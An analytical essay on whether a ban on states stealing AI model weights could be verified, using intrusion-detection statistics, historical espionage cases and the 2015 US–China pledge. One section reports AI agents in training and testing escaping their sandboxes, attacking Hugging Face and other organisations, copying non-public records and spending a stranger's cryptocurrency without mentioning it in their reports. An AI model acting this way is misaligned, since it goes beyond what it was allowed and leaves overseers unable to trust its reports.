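Mandiant's published figures don't allow even the simple capture–recapture calculation. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) explains that when two inspectors check a product, the method needs counts of the defects that only the first found, that only the second found, and that both found. Mandiant credits the discovery of each intrusion to a single source, which is why its shares add up to 100%. The recorded overlap is therefore always zero, and the formula would require dividing by it. Recording later finders too would help less than it might seem, because a victim who has already heard about an intrusion from the police can no longer discover it independently.

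*Estimating The Number Of Ransomware Attacks* (Meurs, Junger and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to three lists of attacks on Dutch businesses between 2019 and 2022. The lists contained 434 police reports, 69 cases from the country's leading incident-response firm and 61 entries from leak pages, the websites where gangs publish data from victims who don't pay. After matching the victims' names, the researchers were left with 477 separate attacks.

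With three lists, Meurs and colleagues could allow for links between pairs of lists, but they still had to assume that there were no more complicated links. For companies with more than 250 employees, 57 attacks appeared on at least one list, and they estimated that about 81 more appeared on none, with a 95% confidence interval from 55 to 123. The other models they tried gave estimates between 72 and 169. For medium-sized companies, the lists contained 88 attacks, and they estimated that about 131 more were missing. They considered their estimate for small companies unreliable.

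Their data also show how estimates from only two lists can go wrong. Among the large companies, 48 attacks were in the police reports and 11 were in the response firm's files, with 10 in both. The Lincoln–Petersen formula gives a total of 53, fewer than the 57 attacks the researchers already knew about. The leak pages listed 19 attacks on large companies, 10 of them also in the police reports, and using these pages instead of the firm's files gives 91. The first estimate is too low because nearly every large client of the response firm had also gone to the police, so the two lists were not independent. Two lists supply only three counts, which is too few to fit a model that includes this link, because it would have four unknowns.

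Meurs and colleagues regard their results as consistent with a survey by Statistics Netherlands, but the match is loose. The survey put a large company's yearly risk of a ransomware attack at 3.2%, compared with 1.3% in their study. They suggest that the survey may have included failed attacks and companies affected only indirectly, which would account for some of the difference.

More importantly for a pledge, the researchers estimated the number of unreported attacks rather than undetected ones, since a company whose files are locked knows it has an intruder. The study is therefore evidence about whether a government would hear of a theft that the victim had noticed. The police had reports of only 48 of an estimated 138 attacks on large companies, or 35%. *Estimating the size of the iceberg from its tip* (Bisogni, Asghari and Van Eeten) likewise investigated unreported data breaches. No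 one appears to have published a comparable estimate of the intrusions that victims and outsiders both missed. Testers who break into a company by arrangement avoid this problem, because they know about their own intrusions whether or not the company notices.

### Finding an intruder without learning what they took

To show that an intruder violated the pledge, a government needs evidence of copying. Most of that evidence is in logs, the records that computers and network devices keep of logins, connections and transfers. Companies delete old logs to save money.

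With the standard 90 days of logs, an investigator who discovers a 393-day intrusion has records of less than a quarter of it. Mandiant adds that some companies keep logs for 360 days, but that even these would miss roughly the first month of the average BRICKSTORM case, when the intruder got in. Security software on individual computers often stores its alerts for 180 days or more, but typically keeps the detailed record of what happened on the machine for only 7 to 30 days. Some of the firewalls in the Sophos cases, which control traffic in and out of a network, kept their logs for seven days by default, and a few for only 24 hours.

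Keeping logs for a few more weeks can matter. If the hypothetical developer had kept its logs for 90 days instead of 60, its records would have begun on 4 March, a day after the first login. It could have seen the copying and might have proved the theft, but it might not have learned how the thief got in or whether the same route was still open.

Intruders also destroy records. Sophos (2023) found that logs were missing in nearly 42% of its cases from January 2022 to mid-2023. In 82% of those, or about a third of all cases, the attackers had turned off logging or wiped the logs. Yoder and colleagues report that in several of the BRICKSTORM intrusions, the backdoor was gone from the machines before investigators looked, and they found it only in old backups. A company without those backups might have concluded that nothing had happened.

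Even logs that survive can be of little use. In one case Mandiant investigated, the client's system recorded all traffic from part of its network to the cloud as if it came from a single address. The investigators knew which machines the intruder had taken over but couldn't separate those machines' traffic from the rest. At an AI developer, where engineers move large files all day, a similar setup could make the transfer of stolen weights indistinguishable from ordinary work.

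In the 2025 ransomware cases, Sophos confirmed that data had left the network 50% of the time and considered it possible in another 4%. The uncertainty was usually due to missing firewall logs. That 4% is a small share, but ransomware gangs don't stay long and often publish what they took. A spy who has been inside for a year and publishes nothing is likely to leave investigators with much more doubt.

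Across all types of attack in the Sophos cases, data typically left the network a little over three days after the attack began. The defenders were fast by industry standards, but they typically detected the attack only after the data had left, by less than two hours. Sophos couldn't name the group responsible in 84% of the cases that consisted of data theft alone.

These losses multiply. If defenders eventually find half of all thefts, and can show in half of those cases that the intruder took something, a government has proof of only a quarter of the thefts. It still has to establish who was behind them.

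Mandiant warns that a company that can't tell what an intruder took may have to assume and disclose the worst. That is sensible for protecting customers, who can change their passwords even if they turn out to have been safe, but much less useful for enforcing a pledge. A developer that found a foreign spy near its weights and had no logs would tell its government to assume the model had been stolen. The government would then have to decide whether to accuse another state of a theft that may never have happened, and that state could ask for the evidence.

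## Tests and incidents where the break-in is known without the victim

Some break-ins are recorded whether or not the victim noticed them. A company may invite testers to attack it, investigators may obtain a criminal's files, or an AI developer may find in its own logs that one of its agents got into someone else's network. Unlike incident-response figures, these records allow researchers to start from the full list of break-ins and count the ones that victims missed.

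If testers break into 20 companies and stay in each for 30 days, and five of the companies notice, the victims' own detection rate is 25% within 30 days. Competing risks are mostly not a problem here, because outsiders seldom alert a company before it notices the break-in itself. Testers don't offer stolen data for sale or attract police attention.

The other 75% is a maximum for the undetected share *u*, because some of the 15 companies might have found the intruder later, perhaps on day 40 or in an audit the following year. If the testers had been real thieves, a cloud provider or an intelligence agency might also have caught a few of them. This maximum applies only to intruders and companies like those in the test.

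### The Pentagon's tests in the 1990s

In 1992 the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), part of the US Defense Department, began attacking the department's own computers over the internet, as an outside hacker would, to test how well their owners protected them. *Information Security* (1996), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, gives the results of 38,000 of these attacks.

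| Stage | Attacks | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| DISA attacked a system | 38,000 | |
| DISA got in | about 24,700 | 65% |
| The target organisation noticed | 988 | 4% |
| The organisation reported it to DISA | 267 | 27% |

The targets missed 96% of the successful attacks, and DISA received reports of about 1.1%, or one in 93. GAO said about one in 150 successful attacks was reported, but its figures come close to that (one in 142) only if failed attacks are included.

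GAO also repeated an estimate that the department had suffered as many as 250,000 attacks in 1995, a year in which military installations officially reported 559. If they reported one attack in 142, as in the tests, the true number would have been about 80,000. An estimate of 250,000 implies one report for every 447 attacks, close to the "1 in 500" in the summary of GAO's findings. The result therefore varies threefold depending on the assumed reporting rate. Anyone who tried to estimate thefts of AI models by scaling up the known cases would have the same difficulty, with far fewer cases to start from.

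Chance hardly affects the 4%, because DISA made so many attacks, but the way DISA counted them matters a great deal. It carried out 38,000 in about four years, or some 26 a day, so each was probably an attempt on a single computer. A spy who wants model weights would usually have to get into several machines, and the victim needs to notice only one of the entries. If each entry carries an independent 4% chance of discovery, the chance that the victim notices at least one of *k* entries is

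1 − 0.96ᵏ

This reaches 50% at 17 entries and 87% at 50. But the chances aren't independent, since a spy who can get past the alarms on one machine can often do the same on the next. The victim's real chance would therefore be lower than the formula gives, though still higher than 4%.

The department's defences were also poor. GAO found that most of its system and network administrators had too little training in security and too little time for it. The department had no uniform policy for responding to attacks, and its rules on reporting them were outdated and inconsistent. The Air Force ran similar tests and noticed more of them, which defence officials attributed to its larger and more experienced response team. An AI developer in 2026 has software and staff that few military bases had in 1995, so the 4% isn't a useful estimate for a modern theft of weights.

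The low reporting rate is harder to dismiss as out of date. Organisations did not report 73% of the attacks they noticed, even though the agency that wanted the reports was part of their own department. A private company that notices a theft has at least as many reasons not to report it.

DISA's staff stole nothing, so their tests couldn't show whether investigators can find out what happened to stolen data. GAO described a real theft from the same period in which investigators couldn't find out. In March and April 1994, two hackers broke into the Air Force's Rome Laboratory in New York State more than 150 times and copied military research data, some of it on artificial intelligence. The Air Force didn't notice for at least three days, which is still quick compared with Mandiant's figures. One of the hackers was British, but investigators never caught the other, so they don't know what happened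 to the copies. Air Force officials told GAO that at least one of the two might have been working for a foreign country, but that suspicion would have been a weak basis for a government's complaint.

### The 2026 test against OpenAI

On 25 July 2026, three researchers from Hacktron AI, a company that sells security tools, reached OpenAI's internal code, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools*. They had been looking for weaknesses at leading AI developers with help from Anthropic's Claude models. *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI* (Bradbury, 2026) reports that they proved their access by using an employee's account to propose a harmless change to an internal code repository. They then stopped, and said they had neither studied nor downloaded the source code. Reports of the test describe no access to model weights.

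OpenAI probably hadn't noticed the intrusion before the researchers reported it. CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* quotes both sides and describes OpenAI responding promptly to the report, but mentions no earlier alarm. In its statement, OpenAI thanked the researchers for contacting it and listed the access it had withdrawn. If its staff had already detected the intrusion, the company would have had good reason to say so, because that would have reassured customers.

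Even if OpenAI noticed nothing, the test was too short to show much about its chances of catching a thief. Hacktron said it got into the repository less than 72 hours after its first discovery, and it reported the flaws immediately afterwards. In Mandiant's 2025 figures, victims who detected an intrusion themselves took a median of nine days, so a company with quite good detection could easily have missed an intruder who stayed for less than three days.

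A rough calculation shows how weak the evidence is. Suppose a well-defended developer notices half of all intruders within three days and a badly defended one notices a tenth. A miss then has a probability of 50% at the first developer and 90% at the second. Someone who had thought the two descriptions equally likely to fit OpenAI would, after one miss, put the chance that it was badly defended at

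0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 64%

That is a modest change from 50%. If the researchers had stayed unnoticed for two months, the change would have been much larger.

The speed of the intrusion is more worrying for verification. A thief with the same access could have copied code within those three days, and the copying might have looked like engineers' everyday work. A developer that typically needs a week or more to find an intruder would usually learn of such a theft after it was over.

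The test was fairly realistic in one respect, because OpenAI's defenders were unlikely to be expecting an attack that day, as they might have been in an exercise with a fixed date. OpenAI has a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting security flaws, and participants can choose when to look for them. Financial Express' *Researchers use Anthropic's Claude to find security flaws in OpenAI* calls the test authorised. But the researchers had also gained access to OpenAI's discussion forum, which the programme did not cover, according to The Hacker News. OpenAI said its reward was only for the flaw on its own side.

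In other respects the researchers behaved unlike spies. They left their proposed change where OpenAI's programmers could see it, though it came from a colleague's account and may have looked like ordinary work. They also didn't need to move much data, or to stay hidden once they had proved their point.

OpenAI fixed its part of the problem about 14 hours after the report and paid the researchers $6,500 on 1 September. Hacktron made the intrusion public on 18 September, 55 days after reaching the code. Researchers commonly wait for companies to repair a flaw before publishing, so the delay isn't suspicious in itself. The public learned of the intrusion from the intruders, and a state that had stolen the code would not have announced it.

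### Intrusions by AI agents under test

In 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into several organisations during training or testing. Their developers hadn't ordered the intrusions but had records of what the agents did. The table compares these cases with the Hacktron test.

| Intruder and target | Entry | Discovery | Who discovered it |
|---|---|---|---|
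| OpenAI's agents, in OpenAI's internal software store | By 26 May | Late May by one team, 5 July by the people who responded | OpenAI, the second time after an outage |
| OpenAI's agents, in a customer's account at the cloud company Modal | Before the attack on Hugging Face | Not established | Not established |
| OpenAI's agents, at Hugging Face | 11 July | About 11 July | Hugging Face |
| Anthropic's models, at three organisations | From April | Late July by Anthropic | Anthropic, and apparently one of the three |
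| OpenAI's models, in public data portals | Not established | Public by 16 October | Not established |
| Hacktron's researchers, in OpenAI's code | 25 July | On their own report | The intruders, unless OpenAI noticed first |

OpenAI's agents misused the company's systems for weeks before they reached Hugging Face. On 12 May, an agent in training left a note for other agents in a store of software packages, according to OpenAI's published timeline. On 26 May, an agent used the store to get onto the internet, which it was not supposed to be able to reach. A team at OpenAI saw some of this in late May, but its significance was not apparent to the leaders who dealt with the problem in July.

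OpenAI discovered the breach because its agents overloaded the store in early July and caused an outage. The investigation that followed showed that the agents had compromised the store, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI dates its detection to 5 July, 40 days after an agent first reached the internet. A thief who copied files at a moderate pace would be unlikely to cause an outage.

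The dwell time in this case would be a few days or 40 days, depending on which discovery an analyst used. The observation in late May would count as a success towards the detection probability *p*, but it achieved little, much like the attacks that military organisations noticed in the 1990s and didn't report. An estimate of *p* will therefore be too optimistic for a no-theft pledge if it includes observations that never reach anyone who understands them.

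Detection on 5 July didn't prevent the next intrusion either. According to METR (2026), a research organisation that investigated the incident, the attack on Hugging Face began with test runs that OpenAI started from 7 July onward. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* dates the attack itself to 11–13 July. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, so the company must have detected it on about the first day.

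When Hugging Face disclosed the attack, it said it didn't know whose agents were responsible. *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (2026), a blog post by the programmer Simon Willison, dates the disclosure to 16 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of its agents' role only about a week after the attack, and that its monitoring had failed to alert the researchers running the test.

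The two companies made the connection partly by accident. After its internal investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some of its login credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI confirmed its responsibility to Hugging Face about ten days after the intrusion began. Hugging Face had detected the attack at once but needed OpenAI's help to establish who was behind it. A foreign intelligence service would hardly have offered that help.

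The agents had also used a customer's account at Modal, a company that runs other firms' software on its servers. Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, said that the customer had left the account open for anyone on the internet to use and that Modal's own platform was not compromised, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI's investigators later found that the agents had used publicly exposed credentials belonging to other outside parties. Without the agents' records, OpenAI would have had much more trouble tracing these victims.

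News of the attack led Anthropic to check the logs of its own security tests, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic discloses that Claude hacked three organizations during internal tests* (2026). Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found three cases of its models entering real organisations' systems, Financial Express reported. The models had been told to attack practice targets and that they had no internet access, but the test environments were set up incorrectly. The earliest cases dated from April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), so Anthropic had held the evidence for about three months without knowing it.

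Spot checks would almost certainly have missed these cases. If each of the three was a single run, Anthropic's staff would have had about a 2% chance of seeing any of them by reading 1,000 of the 141,006 runs at random. They needed a reason to search every run, and they got one from another company's bad news. An AI developer that keeps its network logs long enough could find an old theft the same way, if a warning from elsewhere prompted it to look.

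*Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) reports that two of the three organisations hadn't noticed the intrusion, which implies that the third had. Anthropic described the methods its models used as relatively basic. In one case, a model got into a database that held several hundred rows of live data. In another, a model published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems before its removal. The count of three organisations doesn't show whether the owners of those systems noticed.

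Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks* that OpenAI's models also broke into live data portals and copied non-public records when they were supposed to look up public data. In a separate task, a model spent test cryptocurrency from a stranger's wallet and didn't mention this in its report. A developer that relied on its agents' reports would have missed that incident, so a count of intrusions by agents has to come from logs.

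Even logs can give an incomplete picture. METR's investigators spent two days at OpenAI's offices at the end of July and returned twice in August, the second time because they had found their set of transcripts incomplete. OpenAI then gave them a fuller set. Almost all the transcripts they reviewed dated from 7 July or later, so they had much less evidence about the agents' behaviour in May and June. OpenAI also chose which records to show them, though it provided more when they asked.

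Criminals' own files can serve the same purpose when investigators get hold of them. VPNCentral's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation* reports that the security company OpenAnalysis recovered material describing the compromise of at least 14 companies by an attacker who used Claude for most of the work. The list alone doesn't give a miss rate, but a researcher could estimate one by asking each company when it first noticed the intruder. That rate would describe an attacker careless enough to lose control of his files, and a state's spies are probably harder to catch.

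### How much these cases reveal about model theft

For four of the outside organisations that the agents entered, it is known whether the victim noticed. Hugging Face did, and apparently so did one of the organisations in the Anthropic cases, but the other two did not. Even if these four were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate would run from 7% to 93%. They are not a random sample, because the cases came to light through investigations that OpenAI and Anthropic made of their own agents and published. Other developers may not have looked as hard.

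Hugging Face's speed is probably a poor guide to how fast a developer would notice a spy. It faced hundreds of agents at once, and METR found that about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages. Activity on that scale is hard to hide, even by falsifying logs. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked. An intelligence service seeking a model would have more reason to be patient and could use far fewer agents, or none. Mandiant's median of 122 days for detected spies seems a better starting point.

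But none of these intruders had to move anything as large as a set of model weights. A company that missed someone reading a few hundred rows of a database might still notice a transfer many thousands of times larger. The organisations in the Anthropic cases may also have had weaker defences than a leading AI developer.

OpenAI's trouble with its own agents is more relevant, though it resembles a case of a dishonest employee more than one of a foreign hacker. The agents were already on OpenAI's machines, and the company could read records of what they did and often of their reasoning. It still took until July to understand what had been happening since May. OpenAI presumably guards its weights more closely than a store of software packages, so its attention may have been elsewhere. But a spy on the staff would leave fewer records than an agent whose every step is in a transcript.

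The cases also give little support to the idea that outsiders find the intrusions that victims miss. In Mandiant's figures for 2025, outside parties discovered 34% of the intrusions that came to light. Here, two organisations missed Anthropic's models, and the operator of the models found those intrusions. A state that had broken a pledge would not search its logs and inform the victim. No independent third party is known to have discovered any of the other intrusions first. Outsiders may have had too little time, since they typically find intrusions that have lasted for weeks, and Hugging Face ended the attack on its systems within two days.

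Developers could produce better evidence by staging thefts of dummy files as large as real weights, without warning the staff who watch the network, but they would need many tests. A developer that caught ten out of ten could still be missing as many as 26% of thefts, because a company with that miss rate has about a 5% chance of catching ten in a row. To bring that limit down to 5%, it would have to catch 59 in a row, which would take almost five years at one test a month. The developer's defences would have changed by then, and the result would apply only to thieves no more skilled than the testers.

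## State theft of company secrets, and how the 2015 US–China pledge was checked

The researchers from Hacktron and the AI agents of 2026 left records of what they did, and none of them worked for a foreign state. Spies don't hand over their records, so when a state steals company secrets, the public usually learns of it from a victim, a security firm or a prosecutor, each of whom knows only part of what happened. For a no-theft pledge, it matters how long the thieves had access, who noticed them and whether anyone could show what they took.

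### The key stolen from Microsoft

In May and June 2023, hackers read e-mail in the Microsoft accounts of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals. The victims included the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel with members from industry, investigated, and its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) gives the fullest account. Microsoft calls the hackers Storm-0558, and several of the board's sources link them to the Chinese state.

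The hackers had a signing key, a secret that Microsoft's systems used to mark login tokens as genuine, so they could forge tokens. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts, but a flaw in its checks let the key work on company and government accounts too. With it, the hackers could open almost any mailbox in the world on Microsoft's Exchange Online service.

The State Department noticed the intrusion first. On 15 June 2023 its security staff saw odd activity in its mail system, and the next day a detection rule they had written, nicknamed Big Yellow Taxi, raised several alerts. The activity could have been normal, and the rule had given false alarms before, but the staff looked into it and contacted Microsoft. The rule needed a log of who had opened which mailbox, which Microsoft supplied only to customers with a premium licence.

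According to Microsoft's published dates, the hackers first got into the mailboxes on 15 May, 31 days before the State Department noticed. The board heard that they might have started earlier, because Microsoft's logs normally went back only 30 days. The hackers downloaded about 60,000 e-mails from the State Department alone. The department, which had raised the alarm, found 12 compromised accounts during June but found a thirteenth only later, through data on a seized server.

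This case has no single detection source. State found the intruders in its own mail, but Microsoft, which had lost the key, learned of the problem from a customer. Microsoft then identified the other 21 organisations, and the board found that nobody else could have identified most of them. Counting by organisation, one of the 22 victims discovered its own intrusion and an outside party discovered the rest.

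A thief who attacks many targets at once takes a risk that a more selective thief avoids. If each of the 22 organisations had a 5% chance of noticing, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would notice was

1 − 0.95²² ≈ 68%

and one alert was enough to expose the whole campaign. A state that wants the weights of a particular model may need to enter only one company. At the same 5%, its chance of discovery would stay at 5%.

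Nobody noticed the theft of the key itself. Microsoft inferred it around 26 June, when its staff saw that someone was signing tokens with a key that should no longer have been in use. They drew up 46 hypotheses about how the hackers had obtained it, including an insider and a quantum computer that could break the encryption. In September 2023 Microsoft published a post saying the hackers had probably taken the key from a file saved when a system crashed, but its investigators had found no such file containing the key. Microsoft admitted the error to the board in November and corrected the post in March 2024, when it still didn't know how or when the key had been stolen.

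Storm-0558 also broke into Microsoft's systems in 2021 and searched for documents about how the company manages identities. If the hackers took the key then, they had it for two years before anyone knew.

In one respect, the key is a better comparison for model weights than the e-mails are, because it was a very valuable secret that Microsoft still had after the theft. But the hackers had to use it on Microsoft's own servers, where a customer could see the effects. Someone who steals weights can run them on computers the developer never sees. If Storm-0558 had been able to use the key in private, Microsoft might never have learned of the theft.

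### Source code and the BRICKSTORM intrusions

The BRICKSTORM intrusions lasted much longer, 393 days on average, and the hackers took company secrets as well as e-mail. Yoder and colleagues report that in several cases the hackers logged in to the victim's internal code store with valid passwords and downloaded whole repositories as ZIP files, as an engineer who wants to work on the code might also do.

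The hackers also copied entire servers quietly. Many companies run their servers as virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software that an administrator can duplicate with one command. The hackers duplicated machines that held passwords, read the files from the copy and then deleted it. They never switched the copy on, so its security software never ran. In one log that Yoder and colleagues published, the hackers deleted the copy 28 minutes after they started making it. A security team that reviewed the list of machines once a day would probably have missed the copy.

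At one company, the hackers installed a new backdoor after the investigation had begun and set it to stay inactive until a date months later. The company had already detected the intrusion, but could easily have believed that the hackers were gone.

Some victims found BRICKSTORM themselves, though with outside help. Mandiant published rules for recognising the backdoor, and several of its customers found it by searching their backups. An analyst might record these discoveries as internal, even though the companies relied on what Mandiant had learned from other victims and might otherwise have had no reason to look. Mandiant thus increased victims' own detection, which the ceiling argument treats as fixed. Gizmodo's *Google Warns That China-Linked Malware Will Haunt Networks for Years* reported that Google expected companies to keep finding traces of the campaign for at least two years.

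The hackers limited how far such help could go. Investigators never saw them use the same web address to control the backdoor at two victims, so finding one address didn't expose the next intrusion. Mandiant had to teach companies to look for patterns of behaviour instead, such as a router logging in to an office computer.

Attribution was also less certain than in the Microsoft case. The suspected Chinese groups include one that Mandiant calls UNC5221. Others have treated UNC5221 and Silk Typhoon as the same group, but Google's analysts don't. It is also unclear why the hackers wanted the code. Yoder and colleagues suggest that it could help them find unknown flaws in the victims' products and then attack the customers. A pledge against commercial theft might not cover stealing code to prepare for more spying.

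### Victims who don't come forward

After the Microsoft intrusion, Google's analysts linked at least one entity tied to Storm-0558 to the group behind Operation Aurora, a hacking campaign that began in 2009. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, the Aurora hackers broke into about 30 companies in search of trade secrets, including Yahoo, Adobe and Morgan Stanley. Only Google admitted it had been hacked and publicly blamed China, so a government that relied on such statements would have known about only one of the roughly 30 intrusions.

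Well-known cases like these are not a random sample of state theft. Aurora became famous because Google disclosed it, and the Microsoft intrusion because the victims included a cabinet secretary and the government ordered an inquiry. The cases show what is possible, such as a customer catching an intrusion that its provider missed, but not how often it happens.

### What the two presidents promised

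The closest precedent for a no-theft pledge dates from 25 September 2015, when Barack Obama and Xi Jinping each announced at a joint press conference that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the online theft of intellectual property (White House, *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China*, 2015). Nine days earlier, Obama had called China's alleged theft of trade secrets "an act of aggression that has to stop" (Congressional Research Service, *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit*). American newspapers had also reported that the Obama administration was preparing sanctions.

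*U.S.-China Cyber Agreement*, a note for Congress by Rollins, Lawrence and colleagues, reports that besides promising not to steal, each side agreed to reply promptly when the other asked for information or help concerning malicious activity online. The White House text, which appears in Akin Gump's *China-U.S. Agreement on Cyber-Theft for Commercial Gain*, adds that the two sides would cooperate in investigations as far as their own laws allowed and keep each other informed of the results. Xi also mentioned a regular high-level dialogue and a hotline.

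The published terms provided for no inspections and no neutral body to judge complaints. Obama said the question was whether actions would follow the words, and that the United States would be "watching carefully". He could impose sanctions if he had proof that someone had targeted American companies. Obama said Xi had told him privately that he couldn't guarantee the behaviour of all 1.3 billion people in China. Obama accepted this, but he wanted assurance that the government was not sponsoring the thefts.

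The pledge was also limited to theft "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors", as quoted in *Cybersecurity firm says China is still hacking American companies, despite agreement* (Addady, 2015). It did not cover ordinary espionage. The theft of Raimondo's e-mail would not have violated it, because the hackers were after government information.

This condition would be a serious weakness in a pledge about AI. A powerful model is useful to an army, an intelligence service and a company, so a state caught with stolen weights could say it wanted them for defence. To reject that excuse, the accuser would need to know what happened to the model after the theft, which is even harder to observe than the theft. A pledge that banned taking the weights for any purpose would be easier to check, but it would require each government to give up a kind of espionage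 that it presumably wants to keep.

China never admitted to stealing commercial secrets. Two days before the pledge was announced, Xi said that the Chinese government did not steal them or encourage companies to do so. CrowdStrike, an American security firm, argued in *U.S. - China Cyber Agreement* that the denial need not conflict with the pledge, because diplomats usually let the other side save face. The firm thought it more important that China had recognised for the first time a difference between spying for the state and spying for companies.

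### Accusations after three weeks

On 19 October 2015, CrowdStrike accused China of breaking the promise. It said hackers associated with the Chinese government had tried to get into at least seven American companies since the summit, five in technology and two in pharmaceuticals (Menn, 2015, *China tried to hack U.S. firms even after cyber pact*). The first attempt came on 26 September, the day after the two countries announced the pledge.

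CrowdStrike saw the attempts because its software was running on the companies' computers. According to CIO's *China reportedly tries to hack U.S. businesses*, its co-founder Dmitri Alperovitch wrote that his list was not exhaustive and included only companies that fitted "squarely" within the promise. Dark Reading reported that he had a "high degree of confidence" that the hackers were Chinese and that he named one group, Deep Panda, which CrowdStrike had tracked for years.

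emptywheel (2015), a blog about national security, objected that none of this proved economic theft. CrowdStrike's timeline showed 11 attempted intrusions, nine at technology companies and two at pharmaceutical companies, but even if Chinese government hackers were responsible for all of them, their purpose was still a guess. The objection has some force. By CrowdStrike's own description, Deep Panda broke into national-security targets as well as commercial ones, and a technology company may hold information of interest to an army.

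CrowdStrike had also stopped the first intrusion before the hackers took anything, and Menn reported that its software had rebuffed the others. This protected the customers but left less evidence about the pledge, because an intruder who is still looking around could be after trade secrets, a particular employee's e-mail or a route to another company. If CrowdStrike had let the hackers continue, their choice of files might have shown what they were after. A company that guards its secrets well will therefore often catch a suspected violator too early to prove a violation. AI developers could reduce this problem by planting dummy files labelled as model weights. An intruder who goes straight for those files reveals an intention without getting the real weights.

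The first attempt, on the Saturday after the Friday press conference, is weak evidence that China intended to break the pledge, because the hackers may not yet have received new orders. Attempts that continued for three weeks are harder to explain by a delay in orders, though large organisations can be slow, and China's hackers did not all answer to one office.

### FireEye's count

The most detailed public measurement of China's behaviour is *Redline Drawn* (2016), by the security firm FireEye, which then owned Mandiant. FireEye counted 262 successful intrusions into victims' networks since early 2013 by 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for its interests. Of these, 182 were in the United States and 80 were in 25 other countries.

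FireEye drew on Mandiant's investigations, the networks it monitored for clients and data from its security products. It judged who was responsible from the hackers' tools, working hours, language settings and choice of targets. No single clue was conclusive, and hackers could fake some, but FireEye argued that even careful hackers make mistakes that reveal who they are.

The number of intrusions under way fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to 40 in July 2015 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less*. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S.* (2016) reported a 90% fall over two years.

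The last figure is probably too low. FireEye's chart shows the intrusions that were active in each month, and FireEye published it in June 2016, only weeks after the final month on it. Many intrusions active in May would not have come to light yet. In Mandiant's figures for 2015, the median dwell time was 146 days. Suppose that every intrusion took exactly that long to discover and that there were really still 40 under way each month. An intrusion would have been active in May 2016 if it began during the month's 31 days or the 146 days before it, a window of 177 days. By the end of May, defenders would have discovered only those that began in the first 31 days of that window. FireEye would therefore have seen

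40 × 31/177 ≈ 7

of the 40. Delay alone could produce a fall almost as large as the one that FireEye reported between July 2015 and May 2016. The true distortion was probably smaller, because FireEye was watching some of its clients' networks all the time and should have found intruders there sooner. But nobody should have read "fewer than five" as a measure of how many intrusions there were.

The earlier fall, from more than 70 to 40, happened before the pledge. Delayed detection doesn't explain it, because any intrusion active in July 2015 had at least ten months to come to light. FireEye dated the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the presidents announced the pledge, and found a further drop shortly before Xi's visit that may have been meant to avoid embarrassment.

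FireEye also described ten cases from the months around and after the pledge. The table gives six of them.

| Period | Victim | What FireEye saw |
|---|---|---|
| August 2015 – March 2016 | US high-tech corporation | Data on navigation software packed into archives, probably for transfer |
| September – October 2015 | US aerospace company | A backdoor and harvested passwords, but no transfer of data |
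| October 2015 – February 2016 | European consulting company | Files on technology for US military projects, ready for transfer |
| Early 2016 | US software company | Hackers viewing files on a navigation project, but no transfer |
| March 2016 | US healthcare organisation | A backdoor |
| April – May 2016 | Four firms linked to semiconductor manufacturing | Entry by three groups, but no data theft |

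FireEye did not report seeing business files leave the network in any of the ten cases. The hackers may have been obeying the new rule, or they may have been preparing for thefts that FireEye did not see. Laura Galante, a FireEye analyst, told Reuters that two of the American companies hacked in 2016 had government contracts. The hackers might have been looking for a route to military information, which the pledge allowed them to steal.

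Navigation technology has both military and commercial uses, and FireEye acknowledged that it could not firmly classify its theft without seeing how the thief used the data.

### Why the count fell

The simplest explanation for the decline is that China kept its promise. Kevin Mandia, who had just become FireEye's chief executive, credited embarrassment over Mandiant's 2013 report on a Chinese army hacking unit, the American indictment of five of the unit's officers in May 2014, and the threat of sanctions just before the summit. These pressures fit the dates better than the pledge does, since the decline began around the time of the indictment. The pledge might have been as much a result of China's retreat as a cause of it. This hardly matters for verification, because a state that stops stealing is keeping its promise, whatever its reasons.

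Changes in the hackers' targets support this reading. FireEye and other firms saw more Chinese spying on political and military targets in Russia, Japan, South Korea and the Middle East. CrowdStrike saw hackers target Indian political groups and Mongolia's mining industry. A researcher at Kaspersky, a Russian security firm, said one group, known as Mirage or APT15, had apparently ended a series of attacks on American energy companies and moved on to government targets in Russia and former Soviet republics. If the hackers had only learned to hide, they should have become harder to see in those countries too.

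A second possibility is that the hackers were busy with a reorganisation. Xi was cracking down on officials who used state resources for private ends, which would include stealing secrets for a friendly company on government time. At the end of 2015 he also moved the army's hackers into a new force equal in status to other military branches. FireEye expected these reforms to result in fewer separate hacking teams and tighter control. On this view, the decline might end once the new organisation had settled in, and any later thefts would be better planned.

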